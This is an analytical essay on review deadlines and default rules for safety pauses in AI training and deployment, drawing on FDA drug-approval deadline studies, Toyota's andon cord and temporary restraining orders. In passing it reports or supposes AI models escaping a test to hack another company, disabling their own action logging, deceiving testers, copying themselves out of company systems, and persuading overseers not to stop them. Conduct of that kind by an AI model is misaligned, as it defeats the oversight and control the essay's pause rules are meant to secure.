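# Review deadlines for paused AI projects, and how a safety pause becomes an indefinite delay

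## What is a safety pause, and what does a review deadline add to it?

A safety pause is a stop to some part of building or running an AI system, made for safety reasons, that the people in charge intend to reconsider later. It may cover training, testing, use by the company's own staff or release to the public. A review deadline is the latest time by which a named person or body must examine the pause and record a decision about what happens next. Without a deadline, the pause is open-ended, and nobody has to decide by a set date whether to restart the work, change it or give it up.

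*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with a binding requirement to stop anything. None of the forty gives a complete account of when operation may resume. The company policies include safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes which AI capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them.

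If nobody has to review a safety pause, it can outlast the danger that justified it, but a review deadline that comes too soon can push people to restart before they understand what went wrong. Both risks depend on details that the word "pause" doesn't specify, starting with which work has stopped.

### What a company can stop

Developers build a large model in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns from a large amount of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds. Each set of tasks is an RL environment, and one training run can use many of them. The company tests the model along the way, usually deploys it internally, and may then release it.

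Pre-training and reinforcement learning (RL) carry different risks, so a company can pause one without pausing the other. A model in pre-training is learning to predict data and normally takes no actions. A model in RL may write and run code, use software tools and, if its environment has a security flaw, reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company kept its largest planned RL run on hold while smaller training runs and tests went ahead. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower pause that covered only the higher-risk RL environments.

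A pause that stops all testing can remove the means of ending it, because reviewers will want evidence from tests before they allow a restart. OpenAI used its smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behavior before going on with the big one. Pausing only the release does little about the danger that a model might itself do something unauthorized, because staff may keep using it inside the company. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, treats that danger as present during development as well as after release.

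### Emergency halts, planned delays and moratoria

An emergency halt is a pause that someone orders at the first signs of danger, before anyone has established the facts. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from working in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Such a halt rests on little evidence because waiting for more would defeat its purpose, so someone has to look for that evidence afterwards.

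In a planned delay, the company already understands the problem, at least roughly, and has specific work meant to fix it. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. A planned delay usually ends when a task is finished ("when the rebuild is done"), which is easier to check than "when we feel safe" but still doesn't set a date.

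Unlike a safety pause on a single project, an industry-wide moratorium stops or slows many developers at once, by agreement or by government order. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, a series of decisions that put safety ahead of speed, from pacing across the field, which needs coordination between governments and industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that in June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. The following month, according to Fortune (2026), AI company employees wrote in an open letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress."

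*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) outlines technical measures that could let governments carry out a coordinated halt. Such a moratorium has to address whether rivals are complying, which no company's internal reviewer can determine. A review deadline in a company's own rules is a more modest measure that binds people who already have the power to restart the work.

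### The parts of a pause rule

A complete pause rule specifies who may stop work, what stops, who reviews the stop, when the review is due, which resumption conditions the reviewers apply, and who decides. Resumption conditions are the written tests that paused work must pass before it restarts.

Perez's theory of stopping mostly covers the earlier parts of this list: what is technically possible to stop, who has the authority, what evidence justifies using it, and whose knowledge counts. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) covers more of the later parts. In its scenario, the US government runs a single project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The proposal specifies most of the six parts.

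| Part of the rule | Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal |
|---|---|
| Who may stop work | Any member of the technical staff, through one duty officer who carries out the instruction; also the President |
| What stops | The training run |
| Who reviews | The internal compliance and risk monitoring teams, then the board and a senior official if the threat is credible |
| By when | A written justification within the hour and escalation within several more; no date for the board's decision |
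| Resumption conditions | A safety case showing that further training would not pose intolerable risks |
| Who decides | The board, if nobody has resolved the concern at a lower level |

The duty officer is to have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it has become persuasive enough to talk the officer out of stopping it. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, halting the run is technically simple, and the delay comes from getting permission.

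A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965. If a paused project needs a safety case to resume, the technical team has to show that restarting is acceptable, and whoever called the pause does not have to show that restarting would be disastrous. But Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and it is unclear how long the necessary research would take. The pause could therefore last for years even if everyone follows the rule, so someone needs the authority to revise the condition or cancel the work.

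It also helps for the rule to name the reviewer and the decider separately, even where one person does both jobs. The reviewer examines the evidence, and the decider commits the organization to a course of action. If the rule names only a reviewer, the review can be finished without anyone acting on it.

### Three deadlines that are easy to confuse

The table's "by when" row covers only part of the timing. Companies can set at least three different time limits, and meeting one does not mean meeting the others.

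The time to a first look is counted from the alarm, and the look only has to settle whether the alarm is real. At OpenAI, for example, when monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. (Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic, but in OpenAI's August account it is up to the staff.) Hastings-Woodhouse's one-hour justification report also sets a time for a first look, although in that scheme the stop comes before the look.

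The review deadline itself is the time limit for reaching a decision, counted from when the work stops. By then, the decider has to record a decision to restart the work, restart it with changes, cancel it, or keep it stopped until a new stated date. Holding a meeting or noting that the matter is under investigation does not meet the deadline.

A pause also includes the time taken to answer a request to restart, counted from the day a team reports that it has met the resumption conditions. During Anthropic's April freeze, the owners of RL environments tested and repaired them, and every repaired environment needed new certification before it could be used in another training run. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. With that many flagged, the wait for certification can determine how long the pause lasts. Anthropic's account gives no time limit for an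 answer.

A company could complete its first review of every pause within a day and still have a pause in its fifth month. It could also answer every restart request within a week and still leave some work stopped forever, because that deadline applies only once a team asks to restart, and the team may have moved on to other work without asking.

### When the deadline passes and nobody has decided

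A review deadline may pass without a decision, so it needs a default rule that determines what happens then. The three basic options are to restart the work, keep it stopped, or refer the decision to someone more senior.

Suppose a company pauses an RL run on Monday, June 1, because the model has learned to switch off the program that logs its actions. The head of safety has until June 15 to decide. The tests take longer than expected, the head of safety is away for part of the second week, and by the end of June 15 no one has recorded a decision.

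If the default is restart, the run starts again on June 16 whether or not the engineers have fixed the logging problem. A reviewer who runs out of time has in effect approved the restart, and anyone who still has doubts must order a new pause.

If the default is to stay stopped, nothing changes when the June 15 deadline passes. The model does no harm in the meantime, but unless somebody sets another date, the pause is now open-ended. The delay hurts the research team but not the person who failed to decide.

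If the default is escalation, the decision goes to the chief executive on June 16 with a new deadline, say June 22. The rule must still state whether the run is on or off that week, and what happens if the chief executive does not decide by June 22. Escalation can pass through several levels, but the last has nobody above it, so the default there must be either to restart the run or to keep it stopped.

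Real rules do not always make clear whether training should stay paused or restart when nobody has decided. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is clear that staff should stop if they are unsure, but it covers only the first half hour, not the weeks that may follow. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal contains parts of two conflicting defaults. A pause of more than an hour needs senior sign-off, which suggests that training restarts without it. Restarting needs a safety case before the board, which suggests that training stays paused without one. Night-shift staff who had neither the sign-off nor the safety case would not know which default to follow.

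A pause can also stay in place by default without a deadline. Perez describes a California bill, never enacted, that would have required a companion chatbot to stop replying after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours. The chatbot would have stayed silent until a human moderator reviewed the case and chose a course of action. The bill had a trigger, a reviewer and a default, but Perez's account mentions no deadline for the moderator to act.

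### A minimum wait is the opposite rule

A minimum wait is a fixed period during which work may not proceed, whatever a review finds. It sets the earliest time work can restart, while a review deadline sets the latest time a decision can be made. The two are easy to confuse because a policy may state either one as "14 days."

In the June example, suppose the head of safety establishes by June 4 that the logging fault was trivial and that the fix works. The run can restart that day under the review deadline, but a two-week minimum wait would keep it off until June 15. If the facts are still unclear on June 15, the minimum wait expires and the company may restart, but nobody has to consider whether it should. A company worried about both restarting too soon and delaying indefinitely can combine the two rules, for example by barring a restart before day 7 and requiring a decision by day 21.

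Some time periods in AI policy are neither deadlines for a decision nor required waits. Perez cites a US executive order of June 2026 directing officials to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before their developers release them to other trusted partners. The 30 days is a maximum for early access, and the order disclaims any mandatory approval before release. Similarly, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models, but the length of the pause doesn't show whether anyone had to make a decision by the fourteenth day or wait until then.

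### What counts as the end of a pause

A pause ends in one of three ways. The work can restart unchanged, usually because the alarm was false. It can also restart with changes. For example, OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its most advanced models in October 2026 with tighter security and no internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Finally, someone with the authority can formally cancel the work. Extending the pause is a legitimate response to a review deadline, but it doesn't end the pause, so the extension needs a new review date.

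Partial resumption, in which lower-risk work restarts while the rest stays stopped, ends the pause only for the work that restarted. This is often sensible, but the remaining pause can be overlooked because the headline is that work has resumed. At the end of August, Anthropic reported that most of its RL was running again while some high-risk environments remained paused "until they can be manually reviewed." Anthropic made restarting them conditional on human review but gave no date, so on the published account their pause was still open-ended.

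Some paused projects are never restarted or cancelled. The work stops, as it would after a cancellation, but nobody has decided whether it is safe. When a project is cancelled, someone concludes that the work is too dangerous or no longer worth the trouble, and takes responsibility for that conclusion. Other people can then dispute it or learn from it, and the staff and computers are free for other things. When a pause just goes on, people leave, the evidence gets old, and newer models overtake the one on hold, so that after a year or two a restart would amount to a new project.

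A pause that is still open has no final length, so an average of finished pauses leaves it out and makes pauses look shorter than they are.

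## Do review deadlines prevent needless delay, or do they force rushed decisions?

Deadlines make people decide sooner. The best evidence on whether they also make people decide worse comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It suggests that some hurried decisions are worse, though researchers disagree about how much. The argument for putting a deadline on an AI pause is mostly about incentives, and it supports requiring a decision by a certain date much better than it supports requiring the project to restart by then.

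### Why a reviewer may wait too long

A reviewer who lets a dangerous project restart can expect blame if something goes wrong, but keeping a harmless project stopped for three extra months will probably draw only some grumbling from the team. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA also worries too much about approving a harmful drug compared with holding back a useful one, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this bias worse.

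*A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market advocacy group FEE, points out that newspapers can name the victims of a bad drug, while people who die waiting for a good one lie in "an invisible graveyard." An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that drug companies seldom protest about delays because they don't want to antagonize the FDA or alarm investors. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* gives a hypothetical in which faster approval causes hundreds of extra deaths but saves thousands of lives, leaving patients better off overall. These publishers all favor lighter drug regulation, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on their politics. Counting only the harm from approvals, and not the harm from delays, will always make slower review look safer.

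Inside an AI company, the blame is less one-sided. The company earns money and standing from its models, and it pays for idle staff and computers every day the work is stopped. Much of the risk falls on people outside the company. The critics' argument therefore fits a safety reviewer better than a chief executive, because the reviewer is accountable for the restart and the cost of delay comes out of someone else's budget. A deadline offsets a real bias toward waiting if the reviewer alone can end the pause, but it adds to existing pressure to restart if the chief executive decides and a rival has just released a better model.

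### What an open-ended pause does to everyone else

An engineer who sees something odd in a training run has to consider what a halt will do to colleagues. Suppose only one alarm in twenty is real. If each false alarm stops work for two days, the company loses 38 days for every real danger it catches. If the stoppage lasts a month, the company loses 19 months, and engineers will learn to keep quiet until they are nearly certain, which defeats the purpose of an emergency halt.

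This is a good argument for clearing false alarms quickly, but a weaker one for setting a short deadline on real alarms. It can even count against a short deadline, because staff who expect management to restart the project on day 14 regardless of the findings may see no point in speaking up.

A pause can also delay the research that would make the work safer. Researchers usually have to run a model to learn why it switched off its logging, and people who build monitoring tools need examples of the behavior they want to catch. OpenAI's smaller runs during its own pause served this purpose. Partial resumption solves this problem, and a deadline only makes someone consider it by a certain date. That can still save months when the answer is obvious and nobody has asked. The reviewer should be a little suspicious of experiments labeled "safety research," since a team that wants its model back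 has an incentive to use the label. The reviewer can check by asking which resumption condition the experiment would help to test.

Evidence also decays during a pause. Witnesses forget details, routine housekeeping deletes logs, and the software around the model changes until nobody can reproduce the fault. A review in month six therefore takes more work than the same review in week one and reveals less. But a company could avoid most of this by preserving the evidence and starting the review at once, and still take its time over the decision.

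Finally, deadlines give some control to people who can't judge the technical question themselves. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) describes the timing of government action as a basic means of controlling agencies, one that legal scholars had largely overlooked. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos, 2023) explains that Congress and the president cannot fully control what an agency decides, but they can use deadlines to control when it acts. Similarly, a company's board members may not know whether an RL environment is secure, but they can insist on an answer by June 15.

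US agencies missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014, according to Mastrodimos. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, define a deadline as a target time with a penalty for missing it. Without the penalty, a deadline does little to prevent delay or cause haste.

### What deadlines did to drug approvals

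The FDA's deadlines did carry a penalty. For two decades before 1992, the agency had no time limit for reviewing new drugs. Under that year's Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agrees to review deadlines. It got six months for "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest. Congress cut the 12-month limit to 10 months in 1997. The FDA had to review 90% of drugs on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Once a drug missed its deadline, it no longer counted toward that goal, so reviewers had much less reason to hurry with it.

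Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published a first study of the results with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in 2008. In the 2012 study, which covered a longer period, Carpenter and colleagues first tested whether the deadlines changed when drugs were approved. For 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated a monthly hazard rate, the rate at which drugs still under review win approval in a given month. For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, the rate in month six was eight times the rate in month four. By month eight it had dropped nearly twelvefold.

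For standard drugs, the rate peaked in month 12 when the deadline was 12 months, and in month 10 after Congress shortened it. Drugs from before the deadlines show no such peaks. Because the peak moved when the deadline changed, it is hard to attribute to anything else.

The researchers then looked at how 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007 fared afterwards, comparing those approved in the last two months before the deadline with the rest. Their statistical model allowed for the disease the drug treats, the year, priority status, how many earlier drugs treated the same disease, and the company's experience with the FDA.

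| Later event | Odds ratio, near-deadline drugs against others | 95% interval implied by the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning (the most serious warning on a drug's label) | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| A dosage form discontinued | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. If companies withdrew 2 in 100 of the other drugs, a ratio of 6.92 would mean they withdrew about 12 in 100 of the near-deadline drugs. The interval for withdrawals is very wide because withdrawals are rare, so the data are consistent with either a modest effect or a huge one. Near-deadline drugs also had more safety alerts, but the difference in discontinued dosage forms could easily be due to chance.

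Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of a review, when the FDA settles the label's wording and consults outside experts. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors worried about a rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. If they are right, a hurried reviewer often approves the same drug a careful reviewer would have, but with poorer instructions for safe use.

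### The dispute over the numbers

The FDA objected as soon as the 2008 study came out. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not reproduce the study's figures. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the FDA, added that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. That leaves only a small and perhaps unusual group of drugs to compare them with, and a few withdrawals or data errors in a small group can greatly change an odds ratio.

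Carpenter's team still found an effect after this first exchange, when its later data gave the odds ratios of 3.27 and 6.92. The FDA's economists did not accept those figures either. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounding variables and used data with clear errors. When they cleaned the data and added the variables, the relationship was "neither robust nor statistically significant."

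Three of the same economists and two co-authors studied the question again in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick and colleagues, 2017), using an internal FDA database. Of 219 drugs, 30 later received a boxed warning and 11 left the market for safety reasons. The timing of approval had no detectable effect on either outcome. But with so few withdrawals, the study could have missed a real effect, and the FDA was in a sense evaluating its own decisions.

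A separate team's findings were closer to Carpenter's. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs and biological treatments approved between 2001 and 2010 for a median of nearly 12 years. They counted 123 safety events, which included official safety communications as well as boxed warnings and withdrawals. Treatments approved near the deadline had 1.90 times the rate of such events (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05).

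The same researchers found that treatments reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the others, so speed by itself was not the problem. Easy cases probably finish early, while hard cases last until the deadline. A difficult drug might therefore be more likely both to reach the last month of its review and to cause problems later, even if the deadline didn't make anyone rush.

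Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided much of this difficulty by looking at when in the year drugs were approved. How hard a drug is to assess should have little to do with whether its review ends in December. Yet across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, nearly 19% of approvals fell in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also bunched before Thanksgiving in the US but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in East Asia but not in Europe or the US.

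Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs, in both the US and the EU. They were no more novel than other drugs, and the dates on which companies applied did not explain the December surge in approvals. In years when that surge was especially large, December drugs had even more reported adverse effects. The US estimate is only borderline significant, and adverse-effect reports are a crude measure because widely used drugs generate more of them, but Cohen and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for market size.

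The finding that deadlines bunch decisions together is about as well established as any in this literature. The bunched decisions are probably somewhat less safe, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The FDA found no increase in risk, Downing's team found that the risk roughly doubled, and Carpenter's team found a larger increase. No one has shown that the deadlines did more harm than good, and Carpenter and colleagues allow that the net benefit may have been positive. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not count the patients whom earlier approval helped, so they don't conclude whether the deadlines did net harm.

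### Why hurried reviewers lean toward yes

The FDA's review deadline requires the agency to act on an application but does not require it to approve anything. A reviewer who runs short of time could refuse the application just before the deadline, which sends the work back to the company. It is therefore unclear why haste would produce bad approvals rather than refusals.

Cohen and colleagues think the FDA is pushed toward approval by what people notice. Everyone can count approvals at the end of the year, while side effects may take years to show up. Companies and patients protest refusals, but hardly anyone protests an approval. This seems to contradict Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who think the FDA is too afraid of approving. Both accounts may be right at different points in a review. Early on, waiting is the safe choice for a nervous official, but near the deadline, lateness becomes the failure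 everyone can see. Carpenter and colleagues note that the penalty for a late decision is certain and quick, while the penalty for a poor one may never come. On this reading, a deadline removes a bias toward waiting but can create one toward approval.

*The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009) mathematically models a regulator who watches evidence about a product build up and approves it once its estimated value, less its apparent dangers, crosses a threshold. Approval brings the regulator a fixed payoff, A. If approving before a set date earns a bonus, D, the payoff becomes A + D, so the threshold drops and the regulator approves on weaker evidence. When the date passes, the bonus disappears and the threshold jumps back up.

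Under this arrangement, good products are approved sooner, but so are some bad ones. The model's central result on errors is that the chance of a wrongful approval never falls as the bonus grows, though it can rise very unevenly. In one set of simulations, the error rate hardly changed while the bonus was small, then rose steeply as the bonus went from 11 to 13 on the model's scale. Whoever sets a real deadline is unlikely to know how close it is to the point where errors start to rise steeply.

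The model also shows why a duty to decide should reward a timely "not yet" as much as a timely restart. Suppose Q is what the reviewer expects to gain from restarting the project, and W is the value of keeping it stopped while evidence comes in. With no deadline, the reviewer restarts the work when Q is greater than W. If the company gives a reward, D, only for a timely restart, the reviewer restarts when Q + D is greater than W, which favors restarting. If a timely "not yet" earns the same reward, the condition becomes Q + D greater than W + D. D cancels out, so the decision again depends on whether Q is greater than W.

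Formally, the FDA's rule already gave reviewers equal credit for approving or rejecting a drug by the deadline. If Cohen and colleagues are right about the pressure to approve, this didn't keep the deadline neutral in practice, because outsiders welcomed approvals. An AI company that wants a neutral deadline therefore has to watch how its executives treat a reviewer who meets the deadline by refusing to let a project resume.

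### What carries over to an AI restart

People tend to make decisions just before a deadline, and Cohen and colleagues found this habit in several countries with different formal rules. Decisions about paused AI projects will almost certainly bunch up before deadlines too. The pressure to approve may well be stronger inside an AI company than at the FDA, because the reviewer is paid by the company that wants the work to restart.

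A rule that work stays stopped when nobody decides will prevent accidental restarts, but it won't prevent a reviewer from hurrying to a bad decision in the final week. Drug review has a similar default, because a drug stays off the market if the FDA misses its review deadline. Carpenter's near-deadline effect, if it is real, appeared under that cautious default.

The drug comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. Carpenter and Grimmer assume that approval is irreversible or hard to reverse, which is usually true for a drug that millions of people take. But a company can stop a training run the day after restarting it if the monitoring works and someone is watching it, so a hasty restart is a smaller mistake than a hasty approval. This no longer holds when the feared event takes only minutes, such as a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

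Cohen and colleagues propose a "holding tank," in which regulators re-examine drugs approved in a busy period before giving the final go-ahead. This would suit the reversible cases, and an AI company could do the same with any restart approved in the last day or two before a deadline.

### When another day of review stops paying

How long a review should last depends on how much another day costs and how much danger it removes. Suppose a pause costs a company $2 million a day in idle computers, salaries and lost sales. Restarting the work now would carry a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million.

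Reviewers normally run the most revealing tests first. Suppose they find a fault on the first day and engineers fix it, which removes 30% of the expected harm. On the second day they find only minor problems, and fixing those removes 10% of the remaining harm.

| Day of review | Expected harm at the start | Share removed | Value of the day | Cost of the day | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10m | 30% | $3m | $2m | +$1m |
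| 2 | $7m | 10% | $0.7m | $2m | −$1.3m |

Of the two days of review, only the first is worth its cost. An extra day is worthwhile if the remaining harm, multiplied by the share the day removes, exceeds the day's cost. The second day costs $2 million and $7 million of harm remains, so the reviewers would have to remove about 29% of it to break even, but they remove only 10%.

Returns usually shrink this way when evidence comes in at a steady rate. In Carpenter and Grimmer's model, the regulator's uncertainty about a product's quality after time t is 1 / (1/s + t/σ²), where s is the initial uncertainty, measured as a variance, and σ² is the noise in the evidence. If both equal 1 and t is counted in weeks, the first week cuts the uncertainty from 1 to 1/2, the second cuts it to 1/3, and the tenth only cuts it from 1/10 to 1/11.

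When further review would cost more than it saves, the company should decide what to do with the project, which need not mean restarting it. The calculation assumes that the project is worth restarting despite the remaining $7 million of expected harm. That is true if restarting would bring $20 million in benefits. If the benefits are only $5 million, the company would lose $2 million on average by restarting, so it should cancel the project or find a cheaper way to reduce the risk.

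Some tests also can't be judged day by day. Imagine one that takes three days, reveals nothing until the end, and then removes 90% of the remaining $7 million. It costs $6 million and is worth $6.3 million, so it is narrowly justified, but a reviewer who judged it after the first day would have stopped it.

The result is also very sensitive to the assumed 1% chance of an accident. If the true chance is 10%, the expected harm is $100 million, and the first day of review reduces it to $70 million. If each later day removes 10% of what remains, another day is worth its $2 million cost while at least $20 million is left, so the review should run through day 13. In the first hours of an emergency halt, nobody can tell a 1% danger from a 10% danger, so a deadline that seemed generous when someone wrote the rule could be twelve days too short. This is the best reason to let the decider extend a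 pause, provided the extension comes with a finding and a new date.

This calculation is unreliable for an irreversible catastrophe. If the harm is $100 trillion, very roughly a year of the world's economic output, and its probability is one in 10,000, the expected harm is $10 billion. A day of review that removes 0.1% of that is worth $10 million, five times what the day costs, so review would continue almost indefinitely. If the probability is one in 100 million, the expected harm is $1 million, which is less than the cost of one day of review. No test that a company can run in a few weeks will distinguish between those two probabilities, so the result depends on whose guess is used.

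Money is also a poor measure here. If the harm is human extinction, nobody is left to compensate, and there are no later gambles whose gains could make up for the loss. The company pays for the delay, while everyone else bears most of the risk of restarting. Waiting also keeps the option to restart next week, while restarting now risks a catastrophe that the company can't undo.

### Stopped until shown safe

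Someone who takes such dangers seriously may object to any deadline. On this view, work that could cause a catastrophe should stay stopped until its developers show that it is safe, even if that takes ten years. The developers should carry the burden of proof because they hold the evidence and stand to profit from a restart. Nobody can predict how long the research will take. Finding out why a model deceived its testers might take three weeks, or it might need a kind of science that doesn't exist yet. A deadline also gives people who are impatient for a restart a date to wait for.

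Frequent reviews can also raise the chance that a dangerous project is restarted by mistake, because the team that wants to restart needs only one approval. Suppose a project is too dangerous to restart, and each review has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a restart. With one review a year, the chance of a mistaken restart within the year is 5%. With monthly reviews, it is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, if the errors are independent.

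Drug regulation starts from much the same principle. Carpenter and Grimmer's baseline is that a product should not be approved until the evidence supports it. The FDA has kept that burden of proof while setting deadlines for its own decisions, so a regulator can have both.

A duty to decide therefore meets much of the objection, because it never obliges anyone to restart the work. The decider can fulfill it by writing, "The work stays stopped because we still don't know why the model disabled its logs; next review September 1." Nobody who believes in "stopped until shown safe" could accept a duty to restart by a given date, or a default under which work restarts when the deadline passes.

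Repeated reviews still carry a danger, but a company can greatly reduce it. It can refuse to reopen a "no" unless the team brings new evidence, so that another review of an unchanged project isn't another chance to approve it by mistake. It can also space the reviews further apart when the missing research will clearly take years. Pressure on the reviewer is harder to remove, and people who hold the strict view have good reason to worry about it, given the drug studies.

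If nobody can say what evidence would show the work to be safe, pausing it "until shown safe" means pausing it forever, although nobody has openly argued for that. Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme comes close to this, because it requires a safety case that nobody yet knows how to build for much more advanced models. Supporters of this rule can answer that nobody should do work that nobody knows how to show is safe. That position is coherent, but it is a reason to cancel the project, which a duty to decide also allows.

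The two sides still disagree about what to do when repeated reviews are inconclusive. People who hold the strict view are content to leave the work stopped. People who favor deadlines want someone to choose at that point between cancelling the project and funding research that could settle the question.

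## What does a duty of prompt review look like where it already exists?

Toyota's factories, the US federal courts, the FDA and the US nuclear laboratories all let someone stop work quickly and expect someone else to respond. The time allowed runs from seconds on an assembly line to a month at the FDA. They differ most in what happens when nobody responds in time. For example, a restraining order lapses, while a drug trial stays stopped even if the FDA misses its deadline.

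### The andon cord

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, or in some plants presses a button, to call for help. According to Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), which draws on the company's own account, a lamp then lights and a supervisor comes. Meanwhile, the line keeps moving to a fixed position that marks the end of one work cycle. It stops there only if the problem is still unsolved, as the Lean Enterprise Institute explains.

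The team leader has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds to fix the problem before the line stops, according to Lean Blog (2026), which relies on Liker and Meier's *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*. In most cases, the leader fixes it in time and pulls the cord again to keep the line moving. If a segment of the line does stop, buffers between segments let the others keep running (Lean Blog, 2024).

Pulling the cord therefore starts a timed review. Work continues during the review and stops by default if the review isn't finished in time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms works the same way, except that staff have to order the pause themselves.

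A 30-second limit is only realistic if someone is free to respond. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) explains that team leaders are supposed to have some time away from making parts so they can answer calls and, when things are quiet, investigate the causes of earlier ones. An organization that copied the cord without paying for this spare time would have many stopped lines.

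Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) cites a 2007 BBC report that found workers pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week at one Toyota plant and about twice a week at Ford. If each pull at the Toyota plant had stopped some part of the line for even one minute, the stoppages would have added up to about 33 hours a week. The short window lets workers raise an alarm with little lost work, which probably encourages them to do so. But the companies also differed in how managers treated workers who pulled the cord, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the window.

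The andon relies on two conditions that an AI company can't count on. An assembly line can run for another 30 seconds with a badly fitted part and do little harm, but a model that is copying itself out of the company's systems could do a lot of harm in that time. The andon also has no deadline for restarting a stopped line, and hardly needs one, because everyone can see that the line has stopped. Few people may notice that a training run has been paused for a month, especially if other projects are using its computers.

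### The temporary restraining order

A temporary restraining order is a court order that forbids someone to do something until a judge can hear both sides. In an emergency, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(b) lets the judge issue one without hearing the other side. According to Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 65*, a law-firm guide whose editors last checked it in May 2026, the person asking for the order must swear to specific facts showing that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the other side can be heard. That person's lawyer must certify in writing what efforts were made to notify the other side and why the judge should not require notice.

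The judge has heard only one side, so the order is short. Under the text in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, it expires when the judge says it does, and no later than 14 days after the judge issues it. The judge may extend it once for the same length of time if there is good cause, which makes 28 days at most, or for longer if the restrained party agrees. Either way, the reasons for the extension go on the record. (An older text still on a court website, the Northern District of Illinois' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, gives the former limit of 10 days.)

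The *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* also require the court to hold a hearing as soon as possible, ahead of nearly all its other business, to decide whether to issue a preliminary injunction, which can last until the trial. If the party that obtained the restraining order doesn't argue for the injunction, the judge must dissolve the restraining order. The restrained party can also ask the judge to dissolve it before the hearing, on two days' notice.

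This is a true review deadline, and its default favors restarting. If the judge does nothing, the order lapses and the restrained party may resume what it was doing. A judge who still sees a danger can issue the injunction instead, which makes the default less risky than it sounds, but someone has to persuade the judge before the order lapses.

Troutman Pepper (2023) describes a 2023 case in which a temporary order expired before the court ruled on the plaintiff's request for a second extension. On July 7 the judge wrote that the court had not had enough time to consider the request before the order expired. On July 25 the judge wrote instead that the order had already expired when the plaintiff asked. On the first account, the protection ended because the court ran out of time, without anyone finding that the danger was over.

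The parties can also agree to take longer. In *Insight Direct USA, Inc. v. Kelleher* (2017), the court issued a restraining order on April 5 and, at both sides' request, set the hearing for April 28, nine days after a 14-day order would have expired. Two cases are too few to tell how often orders lapse or run long, but they show that 14 days is sometimes too short, even when the question is whether one person broke an agreement.

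An emergency halt of an AI project resembles a restraining order in that someone orders it in a hurry, on one side's evidence. But a restraining order that lapses too soon usually hurts the party who asked for it, while a dangerous training run that restarts by default could hurt people who never knew about the pause. The written reasons, the early hearing and the limit on each extension would still be useful if the work stayed stopped by default.

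### The clinical hold

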